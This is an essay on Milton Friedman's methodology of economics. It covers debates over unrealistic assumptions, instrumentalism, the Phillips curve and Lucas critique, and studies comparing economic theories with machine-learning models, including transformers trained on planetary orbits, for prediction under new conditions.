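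These arguments show that Friedman was wrong to separate testing assumptions so sharply from testing predictions. But the more realistic of two assumptions does not always predict better, as in the case of the ball dropped from 30,000 feet.

### Harmless and harmful ways of being unrealistic

Part of the trouble was that "unrealistic" has several meanings. The philosopher Ernest Nagel, another speaker in 1963, distinguished three, which Ivarola summarises. An assumption may leave things out, such as the eye colour of wheat traders. It may describe an idealised case, or it may be false. Nagel thought only falsehood was a problem, but idealisation can also lead to false claims. A description of a perfectly competitive market is harmless in a textbook, but an economist who applies it to the steel industry is making a claim about steel that may be false.

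Deichsel and Pyka list their own acceptable kinds of unrealism. Assumptions are always incomplete, and they go beyond what anyone can observe because nobody can observe causation itself. They may also contradict common sense, as Galileo's law of falling bodies did. These points are reasonable, but an assumption can have any of these features and still be true, so the list gives no reason to tolerate an assumption that economists know to be false.

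Some readers take Friedman to mean that false assumptions make a theory better. Mäki points out that economists would then do even better to assume that firms try to maximise their losses. The milder claim, that realism is irrelevant, should apply equally to realistic and unrealistic theories, but Mäki finds that Friedman applied it unequally. Friedman attacked Edward Chamberlin's theory of monopolistic competition because economists had adopted it in search of more realistic assumptions, without arguing that it predicted worse.

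In 1981 the philosopher Alan Musgrave classified assumptions by how they are used. A theory of price differences between towns might begin, "Assume that transport costs nothing." The economist may mean that transport costs are too small to affect the result, which is a negligibility assumption. For diamonds it is probably true, even though transport is never free. The economist may instead mean that the theory covers only goods that cost almost nothing to move. This is a domain assumption, and it excludes goods such as bricks. Or the economist may be simplifying the calculation for now and planning to add transport costs later, which is a heuristic assumption.

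On this account, an important theory needs true negligibility assumptions, which is almost the reverse of Friedman's slogan. Musgrave also warned that economists can slip from one kind of assumption to another without noticing. If the theory fails for bricks, its author may keep the wording but say that it was only ever about light goods, so that it now predicts less. If it then fails for some light goods, the author may say, again without changing the wording, that it was only a first step, and it predicts less still.

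Deichsel and Pyka think this is partly a dispute over words. One can call the assumption about eye colour realistic because eye colour has no effect on prices, or unrealistic because traders do have coloured eyes. They add that a false negligibility assumption soon leads to false predictions, so Friedman's test will expose it. But the test can expose it only where someone has run it, and the claim that transport costs are negligible could pass every test for years while fuel was cheap.

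The economist Dani Rodrik gives a more practical rule, which Ivarola reports. An assumption is critical if making it more realistic would substantially change the model's conclusion, and only critical assumptions need to be realistic. The monopolist who passes on a tax in full, and so looks like a competitive industry, shows how this works. That result depended on a particular demand curve. Suppose that demand is a straight line, Q = a − p, where a is a constant. The profit, (p − c)(a − p), is then greatest when

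p = (a + c)/2

A tax of t raises the unit cost from c to c + t, so the price rises by only t/2. An economist who wrongly assumed perfect competition would predict that a 10-cent tax raises the price by 10 cents, when it would raise it by 5. Whether the false assumption matters depends on the shape of the demand curve, so the economist has to know something about the market to judge whether it does.

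Jaakko Kuorikoski and Aki Lehtinen draw a related distinction between substantive assumptions, which concern the causal mechanism at the centre of a model, and auxiliary ones, which only make the mathematics manageable. One can check an auxiliary assumption by replacing it and seeing whether the conclusion still follows. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which Deichsel and Pyka describe, is a good candidate for this check. Black and white counters on a checkerboard represent the residents of a city. A counter moves to the next free space if too few of its neighbours share its colour. Even if the required share is only 30 per cent, the colours separate completely within a few rounds.

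Deichsel and Pyka use Schelling's segregation model to argue that unrealistic assumptions need not be a drawback. They are right about the checkerboard, provided the colours also separate on boards of other shapes. But the model also assumes that residents move when they have too few neighbours like themselves. If the residents of a real city don't behave like that, the model doesn't explain why that city is segregated, even if its pattern closely matches the city's map.

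### The used car

Hausman thought that Friedman's critics had missed the argument that economists actually found persuasive. In "Why Look Under the Hood?", a short essay from 1992, he reconstructed it in three steps:

1. A good hypothesis makes correct and informative predictions about the phenomena that economists want it to explain.
2. Therefore, the only test of a hypothesis is whether it makes such predictions.
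3. Therefore, everything else about it, including the realism of its assumptions, is irrelevant to judging it.

He then applied the same reasoning to buying a used car:

1. A good used car is safe, economical and comfortable to drive.
2. Therefore, the only test of a used car is whether it drives safely, economically and comfortably.
3. Therefore, nothing that a mechanic finds under the hood is relevant to judging it.

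Hardly anyone would accept this conclusion about cars. In both arguments, step 3 follows from step 2, and the mistake is in the move from step 1 to step 2. Step 1 defines a good car, while step 2 is about how to find out whether a car is good. Step 2 would follow only if a road test could cover every journey the car will ever make, leaving the buyer nothing important to learn about its performance. But a real road test is a small sample, and a mechanic can learn something about how the car will perform on other journeys.

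Some invented figures show how much the mechanic might add. Of 100 cars that pass a half-hour road test, suppose that 20 have a cracked hose. Within a year, 16 of those 20 break down, and so do 8 of the other 80. Then

P(breakdown | passed) = 24/100 = 24%

P(breakdown | passed, cracked hose) = 16/20 = 80%

P(breakdown | passed, sound hose) = 8/80 = 10%

All 100 cars did equally well on the road, but a buyer who looks at the hose can avoid most of the bad ones. In the same way, a false assumption can be evidence about how likely a theory's next prediction is to succeed, even though its past successes still count.

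Hausman accepts, for the sake of argument, that economists want only correct predictions about a chosen class of phenomena. His objection still holds, which makes it harder to dismiss than Wong's. He agrees that some faults don't matter. A broken air conditioner makes little difference in Alaska, and an economist studying the grain market can safely assume that grain is infinitely divisible. Inspection is less important after a long record of good performance, and most useful after a breakdown or before a new use. Hausman thinks economists need it more than car buyers do, because a road test is easier to interpret than a statistical study of an economy.

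Deichsel and Pyka call this criticism an attack on a straw man. Friedman wrote that assumptions should be "sufficiently good approximations for the purpose in hand", so he cannot have thought them irrelevant, and Hausman asks for much the same thing. But Friedman added that only a theory's predictions can show whether the approximation is good enough, while Hausman denies that predictions about the chosen phenomena are the only evidence. Deichsel and Pyka also object that critics such as Hausman want theories to predict successfully over a broad range, which may be impossible because there is no "theory of everything". Hausman's argument doesn't require such a theory, just as a mechanic can notice a cracked hose without knowing everything that might go wrong with a car.

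### The case for not asking

Boland first argued in 1979 that instrumentalism contains no logical error. In a valid argument, true assumptions guarantee a true conclusion, and a false conclusion shows that at least one assumption is false. But false assumptions can also lead to a true conclusion, so a true conclusion does not show that the assumptions are true. For example, "all whales are fish" and "all fish live in water" together imply that all whales live in water, which is true although the first premise is false. An instrumentalist who wants only the conclusion makes no error in using that premise, and does not claim that success proves it. Boland contrasts this with pragmatism, which on his account treats whatever works as true.

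Boland's example is a television repairman who believes little green men live inside the tubes. When a set stops working, he decides one of the men has died and replaces the tube. If the set then works, the owner has no reason to question him about electromagnetism.

This is fair up to a point, but the owner can see that the set works, and Boland himself specifies that the success is not in doubt. A forecaster usually has to act before the result is known. The tube may also burn out again, since a repairman who blames dead green men has no reason to look for the underlying fault. Boland shows that false assumptions can yield true predictions, but not that they are as likely to do so as true ones. In 1984 Hoover disputed that instrumentalism is sound even for short-run practical policy, the use for which Boland and William Frazer had recommended it.

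The philosopher Julian Reiss, whom Picchio lists among the sceptics about causal explanation in economics, defended instrumentalism in 2012, giving it "three cheers". Reiss argues that truth is redundant once a model is useful, and that economists should do what they can rather than search for causal structures they may never find. That is sensible advice about a model that already serves its purpose. But when an economist is deciding whether to use the model for a new purpose, its usefulness is still in doubt, and whether its assumptions are true is part of the evidence.

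Deichsel and Pyka's own position is close to this. They read Friedman as a pragmatist in a looser sense than Boland's, someone who suspends judgement about truth and weighs a theory's advantages and disadvantages for a given problem. They point out that people still use Newton's mechanics, although physicists know that it is false. But physicists also know how large its errors are. For an airliner flying at 250 metres per second, relativity changes Newton's figure for momentum by less than one part in a trillion. Engineers can ignore the error because they can calculate its size from a better theory. Economists can seldom say how large an error they introduce by assuming that firms maximise profit.

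### Can brain data count against an economic model?

Economists have since had a similar argument about brain scans. In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) opposed colleagues who wanted to judge economic models by evidence from neuroscience. Standard economics infers preferences from choices. If a shopper regularly takes apples when pears cost the same, the economist records a preference for apples and doesn't ask what happened in the shopper's brain. Gul and Pesendorfer, as quoted by Picchio, say that brain evidence cannot refute such models, which "make no assumptions or draw no conclusions about the physiology of the brain".

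This position is stronger than Friedman's, because a model that leaves out the brain makes no false claim about it. Econlib (2006) agrees that findings about one subject cannot contradict a theory about a completely different one, just as no study of cats could disprove a theorem about prime numbers. But it objects that Gul and Pesendorfer come close to separating economics from other subjects by definition. *How mindless is standard economics really?* argues that standard economics already uses evidence other than choices, because parts of its theory have content that no procedure for observing choices can reveal.

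Even if brain data cannot refute a model, they may be relevant to how far economists should trust it, just as a cracked hose is a reason to trust a car less even if it drove well this morning. Clithero, Tankersley and Huettel (2008), in *Foundations of Neuroeconomics*, concede that data on behaviour could in principle test any economic model, but reply that nobody can collect all of it. Suppose researchers want to know how anger, depression, elation and lack of sleep affect decisions. Each may be present or absent, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and studying six age groups would make 96. Knowledge of the brain can help researchers decide which of these to test first.

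Brain scans can also help separate causes that produce the same choice. One shopper buys a discounted coat because it is tempting, and another buys it to avoid regretting a missed bargain. Clithero and colleagues think temptation and regret probably depend on different brain processes. If so, scans could suggest new experiments to tell them apart, such as making both shoppers wait a day before they pay.

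Another objection is that scans of a few dozen people cannot explain the behaviour of millions, because markets and societies have patterns of their own. Clithero and colleagues respond with the example of drug addiction. Nobody thinks the brain fully explains drug abuse, but research on its mechanisms has helped explain why treatments such as nicotine patches work, and has led to changes in public policy.

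Picchio separates a weak claim, that brain data may be relevant to judging an economic model, from a strong one, that neuroscience should replace the concepts of economics. These arguments support only the weak claim, and for now brain data have limited practical value. The most common scanning method measures the combined activity of hundreds of thousands of nerve cells, and many brain regions take part in several tasks. Behavioural experiments are also much cheaper and can include far more people.

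## Why can a successful prediction fail when conditions change?

A prediction based on a past pattern can fail when conditions change because the pattern lasts only as long as its causes do, and we can't identify those causes from the pattern alone. Friedman's critics often use this to object to his whole method. They argue that prediction without a known mechanism is bare induction, which explains nothing and gives no warning of when it will fail. The objection has some force against people who only forecast, and much more against people who want to use a pattern to change something.

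### The national-flower rule

Mises Wire's *A Critique of Black Box Economics* makes the objection with an absurd rule, that foreign powers will invade any country with a national flower. Japan (cherry blossom), France (lily) and the United Kingdom (rose) have all been invaded. According to the essay, an instrumentalist can reject this rule only if it predicts badly, not because flowers have no plausible way of causing invasions. To establish a cause, a researcher must show that it came first, that it is substantially related to the effect, and that no third factor accounts for both. Nobody can rule out every third factor, so the essay concludes that economists can't make causal claims without mechanisms and a preference for simple theories.

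The example is less damaging to Friedman than it looks, because the flower rule does predict badly. It sets no date, so a country that has never suffered an invasion doesn't contradict it. It also needs a comparison with countries that have no national flower. Suppose that 180 countries have one and 20 do not, and that foreign armies have at some time invaded 162 of the first group and 18 of the second. Then

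P(invaded | flower) = 162/180 = 90%

P(invaded | no flower) = 18/20 = 90%

On these invented figures the flower adds nothing to a forecast. Friedman could throw the rule out without mentioning mechanisms.

He would find it harder if the two percentages differed. Perhaps old states are more likely than new ones to have a national flower, and have also had more time to be invaded. A flower would then be a sign of past invasion, as a falling barometer is a sign of a storm, and someone guessing at an unfamiliar country's history would do better by using it. But abolishing the flower would not make a country safer, and a government could not learn that from the correlation alone.

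The essay's real-world evidence is the 2008 financial crisis. It argues that instrumentalist models missed the crisis because economists had fitted them too closely to a period of stability, while many Austrian-school economists gave accurate warnings because they looked at underlying causes. The Mises Institute, which publishes Mises Wire, exists to promote that school. The essay doesn't name any of these forecasters or count the crises they predicted that never came. An economist who warned of a collapse every year for 20 years, during which two occurred, would have predicted both but given 18 false warnings. Without a full list of their forecasts, nobody can tell whether the Austrians understood the banks better than their colleagues or were just more pessimistic.

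### Explanations that are hard to vary

A more careful version of the objection starts from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume's point that past sunrises don't guarantee another one tomorrow. Habaraduwa (2024), in *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations*, adds that scientists expect the sunrises to end when the sun dies, billions of years from now. That prediction came from a theory of what the sun is, and nobody could have reached it by extending the record of sunrises. Similarly, physicists used general relativity to predict black holes before anyone had observed one.

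Habaraduwa criticises machine learning, in which a computer adjusts a model's internal values until the model fits a set of examples. People who rely on the model assume that new cases will resemble those examples. A distribution shift is a change between the conditions in which people fitted or tested a model and those in which they use it. Habaraduwa thinks good explanations hold up across such a shift and models built by induction can't. Experiments can partly settle whether this is true.

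Habaraduwa borrows the physicist David Deutsch's criterion that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that nobody can change its details without spoiling its account of the facts. In Greek myth, the seasons change because of the goddess Demeter and the contract that married her daughter to Hades. A storyteller could substitute another god or another contract, and the myth would account for winter just as well. The modern explanation is that the earth's axis is tilted, so that each hemisphere leans towards the sun for half the year. If the tilt were different, the seasons would be too. The tilt also implies that Australia has winter while Greece has summer, which an astronomer in Greece could have worked out without observing Australia. Deutsch calls an explanation's ability to go beyond the original observations "reach".

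The flower rule is very easy to vary. Mises Wire mistakenly calls it "the flag theory" at one point, and the argument reads just as well.

But an explanation can be hard to vary and still be false. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier explained a small irregularity in Mercury's orbit by the pull of an undiscovered planet, or group of small bodies, nearer the sun. Similar reasoning had already led him to Neptune, and the new explanation was precise enough for astronomers to search for the planet. They never found it. A proposed mechanism is a conjecture too, so people have to test it by its predictions, as Friedman said they should.

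Habaraduwa also draws the line between predicting and explaining too sharply. In 1801 the astronomer Giuseppe Piazzi made 22 observations of the asteroid Ceres before losing it in the glare of the sun. The mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss worked out where it would reappear by adjusting the six numbers that define an orbit until they fitted Piazzi's observations. Habaraduwa treats this as prediction without explanation, and credits the explanation to Johannes Kepler's laws of planetary motion. But Gauss took the form of the orbit from those laws. Many other curves would have passed close to the same 22 points but led astronomers to the wrong part of the sky. Kepler's laws describe the shape and timing of orbits without giving a cause, which Newton supplied later. So Gauss could predict well beyond his data using a regularity that had no known mechanism, as long as the regularity still held.

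### The Phillips curve as a menu

A government that acts on a pattern in the economy can change that pattern, because its own policy is one of the conditions behind it. Astronomers don't face this problem, since their predictions don't affect the planets' orbits.

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips reported that wages in Britain from 1861 to 1957 rose faster when unemployment was low. Other economists then related unemployment directly to the rise in prices and called the result the Phillips curve. Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow presented an American version in 1960 as a "menu of choice between different degrees of unemployment and price stability". Mankiw and Reis (2018), in *Friedman’s Presidential Address in the Evolution of Macroeconomic Thought*, quote this phrase and think most readers took it literally, to mean that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting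 more inflation. Samuelson and Solow also warned, but only as a caveat, that people's expectations might shift the curve over time.

The curve did not show why the two quantities moved together. Picchio gives two possible explanations. Extra spending might lower unemployment and raise prices separately, or it might lower unemployment, which would raise wages and then prices. Both explanations fit the curve, and neither includes workers' beliefs about future prices.

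Historians disagree about how many economists read the curve as a menu. Forder, in *Friedman's Nobel lecture reconsidered*, argues that orthodox economists of the time did not accept Phillips's analysis and that very few used it to recommend inflation. *What was the message of Friedman's Presidential Address* argues that Friedman's aim in 1967 was to promote policy rules over officials' discretion, not to attack policy based on the curve. If they are right, Friedman's opponents were less naive than he later made out, but his argument about expectations doesn't depend on how many economists had read the curve as a menu.

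### Friedman's argument from expectations

When Friedman spoke to the American Economic Association in December 1967, the Phillips curve still seemed to work. His Nobel lecture, *Inflation and Unemployment* (1976), compares five-year averages for seven countries. In the United States, unemployment fell from 5.5 per cent in 1961–65 to 3.9 per cent in 1966–70, while inflation rose from 1.3 to 4.2 per cent a year. Anyone using the curve would have expected inflation to rise as unemployment fell.

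Friedman (1968), in *The Role of Monetary Policy*, the published text of the 1967 address, argued that Phillips had failed to distinguish money wages from real wages, meaning what the money will buy. Phillips had implicitly assumed that everybody expected stable prices and would go on expecting them whatever happened. Friedman then asked what would happen if a central bank tried to hold unemployment at 3 per cent when the "natural rate" was higher. The natural rate is the level of unemployment at which real wages are under no unusual pressure to rise or fall. It depends on such things as how easily workers can find out about vacancies, and it can change.

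Suppose the central bank creates money faster, people spend more, and a factory can charge 5 per cent more for its goods. It raises a worker's pay from $100 a week to $103. Labour is now about 2 per cent cheaper relative to the price of the goods, because 103/105 is roughly 0.98, so the factory wants to hire. Workers still judge pay by the old prices, so they see a 3 per cent rise and more of them want the jobs. Unemployment falls. Then the workers notice that shop prices have also risen by 5 per cent, and they ask for $105. At that wage, labour costs the factory as much in real terms as it did at the start, so the factory no longer has a reason for the extra hiring.

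The central bank would have to surprise the workers again, with still faster inflation, to keep unemployment at 3 per cent. Friedman concluded that the trade-off is always temporary because it comes from unanticipated inflation. In his personal judgement, the initial effects last "something like two to five years" and full adjustment takes a couple of decades.

A small model shows how the curve could fit the past perfectly and then fail:

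π = πᵉ − (u − 5)

Here π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation that people expect and u is unemployment, all in per cent, and the natural rate is 5. A point of expected inflation adds a full point to actual inflation, because people build it into their wages and contracts. If prices have been stable for years, people expect no inflation, so πᵉ = 0 and

π = 5 − u

An economist who plots the figures from those years will find exactly this line. Unemployment of 4 per cent goes with inflation of 1 per cent, and unemployment of 6 per cent goes with prices falling by 1 per cent. Because expectations never changed, the figures don't show that expectations matter. Friedman later wrote that the real data "flashed no warning signals".

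Now the government decides to hold unemployment at 3 per cent. On the fitted line, inflation will be 5 − 3 = 2 per cent every year. But suppose people expect each year's inflation to equal the previous year's.

| Year | Expected inflation | Inflation on the fitted line | Actual inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2% | 0 + 2 = 2% |
| 2 | 2% | 2% | 2 + 2 = 4% |
| 3 | 4% | 2% | 4 + 2 = 6% |

The forecast is exactly right in the first year, so even a one-year test of the new policy would have supported the curve. To bring inflation back down to 2 per cent in the fourth year, when people expect 6, the government needs 2 = 6 − (u − 5), which means unemployment of 9 per cent. The fitted line predicts that 3 per cent would be enough.

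Friedman wrote in a footnote that the Phillips curve should be reasonably stable in any period when the average rate of inflation, and so the expected rate, was fairly steady. Economists could not have learned of this condition in advance from a long record of successful predictions if inflation had been steady throughout. They could have inferred it from even a rough account of how workers and employers make decisions.

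### The 1970s

The American averages for 1971–75 did not fit the old curve. Inflation rose again, to 6.7 per cent a year, but unemployment also rose, to 6.1 per cent. Between the late 1950s and the early 1960s, inflation and unemployment had moved in opposite directions in five of the seven countries that Friedman compared. Between 1966–70 and 1971–75 they did so only in Italy, where both had risen sharply since 1973. Mankiw and Reis call the forecast of the 1970s stagflation, when inflation and unemployment rose together, one of macroeconomics' greatest successes in predicting beyond the data.

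The success was incomplete. In the 1968 argument, unemployment returns to its natural rate however high inflation is. Friedman admitted in his Nobel lecture that this hypothesis "has not proved rich enough" to explain why, by then, high inflation often came with higher unemployment. The rise in oil prices in 1973 had disrupted production everywhere, so the seven countries were not seven independent tests, although in most of them inflation and unemployment had begun rising together before then. Friedman also thought the American natural rate had risen, partly because more women and teenagers were looking for work. He conjectured that high inflation tends to be erratic, which makes prices a poorer guide for businesses and could raise unemployment for decades. These additions to his hypothesis needed testing as much as the original did.

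### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas stated the problem in a general form, which economists call the Lucas critique. People decide what to buy, produce and charge partly by what they expect the government to do. When policy changes, they decide differently, so the relationships that an economist estimated from their earlier decisions change too. Suppose an economist uses the equation

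y = F(x, θ)

where x is something the government controls, y is the result, and θ stands for the parameters, the numbers that the economist estimates from past data and treats as fixed. Lucas's point is that θ depends on the policy in force, λ:

y = F(x, θ(λ))

The economist has data from the old policy, λ₀, and so estimates θ(λ₀), but the result of a new policy, λ₁, will depend on θ(λ₁). More data from the old policy doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of θ(λ₀) more exact. In the worked example, the parameter is the 5 in π = 5 − u. This 5 was really πᵉ + 5, which rises under the new policy to 7 in the second year and 9 in the third.

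Suppose a shop's customers buy twice as much coffee in the weeks when it takes 20 per cent off the price. The manager makes the discount permanent, expecting to sell twice as much every week. But many customers had been stocking up because they knew the price would soon rise again, and now they have no reason to stock up. The sales records were accurate, and forecasts based on them would have stayed good if the manager had kept to occasional discounts.

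Lucas's argument shows that parameters may change with policy, but it doesn't show by how much. For a small change, an economist may make only a small error by treating the parameters as fixed. In the example, the effect of one extra point of unemployment stayed the same.

Many economists responded by building models from the decisions of individual firms and households, which they call microfoundations, but the predictions of such models can still be wrong. Mankiw and Reis describe a later Phillips curve that rests on how firms set prices. Each firm changes its prices only now and then, so it considers its future costs when it sets them. In 1994 the economist Laurence Ball showed that, on this theory, an announced reduction in inflation should cause a boom, which almost never happens in reality.

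A simplified version shows why the two theories disagree. Suppose a central bank announces that it will bring inflation down from 6 per cent to 4, then 2, then 0, and everyone believes it. In the year when inflation is 4 per cent, workers who look back expect 6, and the earlier equation gives

4 = 6 − (u − 5), so u = 7

If firms look ahead, the relevant figure is next year's 2 per cent, and

4 = 2 − (u − 5), so u = 3

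One theory predicts a slump and the other a boom, although both describe how people make decisions. Friedman had mentioned a real case in 1968. When Brazil cut its inflation from more than 75 per cent a year to about 45, unemployment at first rose sharply, because wages kept rising faster than prices.

In the early 2000s, economists revised the newer curve by assuming that firms partly link their prices to past inflation. The revised model fitted four decades of American data reasonably well. Then the curve shifted again in the decade before 2018, and the earlier estimates no longer held.

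### Did Friedman break his own rule?

Picchio argues that Friedman could not have criticised the Phillips curve as he did if he had followed his 1953 essay. Under the essay's relevance criterion, only the curve's record on inflation and unemployment mattered, and that record had been good so far. Picchio imagines an opponent using the essay against Friedman. The opponent says that the curve assumes expectations don't adjust to inflation, and that it doesn't matter whether this is realistic as long as the assumption works. Friedman could appeal to the indirect evidence he allows in section IV, but the opponent could reply that such evidence may be used to support a theory but never to discredit one, since Friedman had accepted his hypothesis about leaves even though leaves can't calculate.

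One can reply on Friedman's behalf that he drew a rival hypothesis from common sense about workers, that it made different predictions about the same phenomena, and that the inflation of the 1970s showed which hypothesis predicted better, as the 1953 rule requires. Friedman gave this account himself in his Nobel lecture, where he wrote that "brute experience" had changed economists' minds.

Friedman also had some evidence in 1968. Besides Brazil, he cited researchers who had found that Phillips curves fitted better when they included price inflation. This makes the breach less clear-cut than Picchio suggests. But he said in the lecture that his early doubts about the curve rested "primarily on theoretical rather than empirical grounds", and they had to rest on theory if he was to give a warning before the curve failed. As with the pin theory, he had looked under the hood, in Hausman's phrase,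 and trusted what he found there over a good statistical fit.

The reply explains why economists were right to prefer Friedman's hypothesis by the late 1970s, but not why a central banker should have listened to him in 1967. By his own estimate, the first effects of higher inflation would last two to five years, during which the policy would have looked like a success. Picchio doubts that Friedman would have been willing to keep quiet until the evidence came in.

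## Do explanatory models or black boxes predict better on new ground?

Explanatory models predict better on some kinds of new ground and black boxes on others, as studies of gambles, orbits, psychology experiments and storms show. Habaraduwa's claim that models built by induction can't stay accurate under a distribution shift is therefore too broad.

Conditions can be new in several ways. Suppose a forecaster has learned to predict orbits from records of many solar systems. Another, similar solar system would be a new sample. Working out the force on each planet, instead of its next position, would be a new task. A planet moving far faster than any in the records would be a more extreme value. Stopping a planet in its path and letting it fall towards its star would be an intervention.

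### New people and new gambles

Machine learning now predicts some economic behaviour better than classic models do. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) gives bargaining outcomes, choices under uncertainty, and people's future jobs and wages as examples. But researchers usually test both kinds of model on data from the same source they used to fit them.

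Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, tested how well a model fitted to one group of people predicts the answers of another. They gathered 44 samples from 14 papers, 30 of them from a single study of risk preferences across countries. In each sample, people had stated the guaranteed sum they would value as much as a gamble with two possible prizes. For example, someone might value a 50 per cent chance of $10 at $3.

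Two of the methods were economic models. In expected utility theory, a person values each prize by its usefulness and weights it by its probability. One adjustable number sets how quickly extra money becomes less useful. Cumulative prospect theory adds that people don't take probabilities at face value. It gives a probability p the weight

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

With δ = 1 and γ = 0.5, a 1 per cent chance counts as about 9 per cent. The fullest version has four adjustable numbers.

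The other two methods were black boxes. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts gambles by a series of yes-or-no questions about their prizes and probabilities. Kernel regression gives the most weight to the gambles in its data that are most like the new one. Both are general-purpose methods with no built-in assumptions about money or risk.

Andrews and colleagues first fitted and tested the methods on different answers from the same sample. Each black box beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 samples, though not by much. They then fitted each method to one sample and tested it on another, for every possible pair.

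| Method | Average error within a sample (random forest = 1) | Range of error on a new sample |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1.21 | $2.56 to $16.41 |
| Prospect theory, four numbers | 1.06 | $2.46 to $15.99 |
| Random forest | 1 | $2.71 to $31.39 |
| Kernel regression | about 1 | $2.75 to $33.62 |

Each range has at least an 86 per cent chance of containing the error on a further sample, provided the new sample is not known to differ systematically from the others. The ranges start at almost the same error, but those of the black boxes extend about twice as far. The random forest still predicted better than prospect theory in about 35 per cent of the pairs. When it did worse, its error could be much larger, and was more than 30 times as large in one pair.

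The black boxes' difficulty came from new gambles rather than new people. Andrews and colleagues tested whether the black boxes had learned quirks of one group of people that other groups did not share. They used the study of 30 countries, in which nearly all the groups had valued the same 28 gambles, so only the people were new. The economic models and the black boxes had indistinguishable ranges of error. The researchers then regrouped the data so that each method learned from one gamble and predicted another, with answers from all the countries in both. The economic models now outperformed the black boxes by even more than in the main comparison.

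A simplified example from the study shows why. Suppose the only training data are that people value a 50 per cent chance of $10 at $3. A decision tree that has seen nothing else will predict $3 for every gamble. In expected utility theory, one can let the usefulness of z dollars be zᵃ and solve for a:

3ᵃ = ½ × 10ᵃ, so a ≈ 0.58

Now suppose a new gamble pays $20 with a probability of 10 per cent and $10 otherwise, and people value it at $11. Expected utility theory predicts

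(0.1 × 20ᵃ + 0.9 × 10ᵃ)^(1/a) ≈ $10.87

The tree is wrong by $8 and the theory by 13 cents, although both fitted the first gamble perfectly. If a second group had valued the first gamble at $4, both methods would have predicted $3 and been wrong by $1.

The full data show the same pattern. In three of the samples, every gamble had the same two prizes, with only the probabilities varying. When Andrews and colleagues used one of these samples for training, they estimated the random forest's error at about 5.5 times that of prospect theory. For the other samples, the ratio was about 1.4. The black boxes also did relatively better when trained on three samples at once.

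This is good evidence that some theories extrapolate better than some black boxes, but it covers only one kind of question and two standard algorithms, mostly with their default settings. It is also awkward for Friedman's critics, because expected utility theory is the hypothesis that Friedman and Savage defended with their billiard player analogy, and few people work out powers of 0.58 before they value a gamble. The theory transferred well because it relates one gamble to another in roughly the right way, and it can do that without describing anyone's thoughts.

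### From orbits to forces

Planetary motion allows a stricter test, because physicists know the true law. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. The network received the positions of the star and planets at regular intervals and learned to predict the next ones. Its predictions were almost perfect even for solar systems outside its training data (R², the share of the variation that the predictions account for, was above 0.9999), so by this measure it passed the test of a new sample.

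Vafa and colleagues then set it a new task. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its star as

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the network, meaning that they trained it a little further, to output this force. They supplied the true force at 1 per cent of the points on the orbits in our own solar system, and the network filled in the rest poorly.

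They repeated the exercise with thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for a short formula that matched the network's outputs. On five samples, the program found five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on the distance between the planet and the star.

As a check, the researchers gave the true masses, relative positions and relative velocities to a very simple lookup method, which predicts from the two most similar known cases. The search then recovered Newton's law from all five samples. The lookup method contains no physics either, so it seems to have succeeded because it started with the right quantities.

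The comparison put the network at some disadvantage because the network had to infer the masses. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but its path around a much heavier star reveals almost nothing about that mass. To compensate, Vafa and colleagues included two true forces from each test system in the training data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it did no better.

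Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest that such networks instead keep enough information for their original task but lose some that a different task would need. The researchers trained a network to predict legal moves, then fine-tuned it to reconstruct the board. It often put pieces in the wrong places, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one.

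Vafa and colleagues also gave a small version of the force test to three commercial models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each had to fill in the forces for five solar systems from 10 known values out of 450, without being told that the values were forces. Most of the results were poor, but all three models date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

### Two challenges to the orbit result

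Two studies from February 2026 cast doubt on the conclusion that a transformer trained on orbits does not learn Newton's physics. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure partly to how the original network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin an unrelated starting code, so the network had to learn that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. It never fully learned this, and without accurate positions it could hardly work out distances or forces.

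Liu and colleagues gave their own transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some random noise to the inputs during training, which stopped small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions a network could use. In Newton's physics, two are enough if the time step Δt is short:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

In a network that could look back at only two positions, the activations (the numbers it computes internally) encoded the force almost exactly, with an R² of about 0.999. In a network that could look back at 100, the R² for the force was about 0.9, but the activations encoded the dimensions of the planet's ellipse almost exactly, with an R² of about 0.998. How far back a network could look therefore determined whether it came to resemble Newton's model, based on force, or Kepler's, based on ellipses.

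The Kepler-like network also predicted orbits better, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise than calculating from the last two. This counts against any simple rule that more explanatory models predict better. Liu and colleagues suspect that a network would need the Newtonian model to predict situations radically unlike its training data, but they did not test this. They also used simpler data than Vafa and colleagues, with a single time step.

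In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) object that fine-tuning changes a network and so may destroy the knowledge the researcher is trying to measure. They left the trained network unchanged and fitted only a simple linear formula to its activations. In systems with conditions outside the training range, such as a star of a different mass, the formula recovered forces that followed the inverse-square law, with a correlation above 0.90. In tests that relied on further training, the correlation could fall to about 0.05. When they repeated the orbit experiment, they found that fine-tuning made the network discard speed and distance, which vary along an orbit, and rely on mass, which stays constant.

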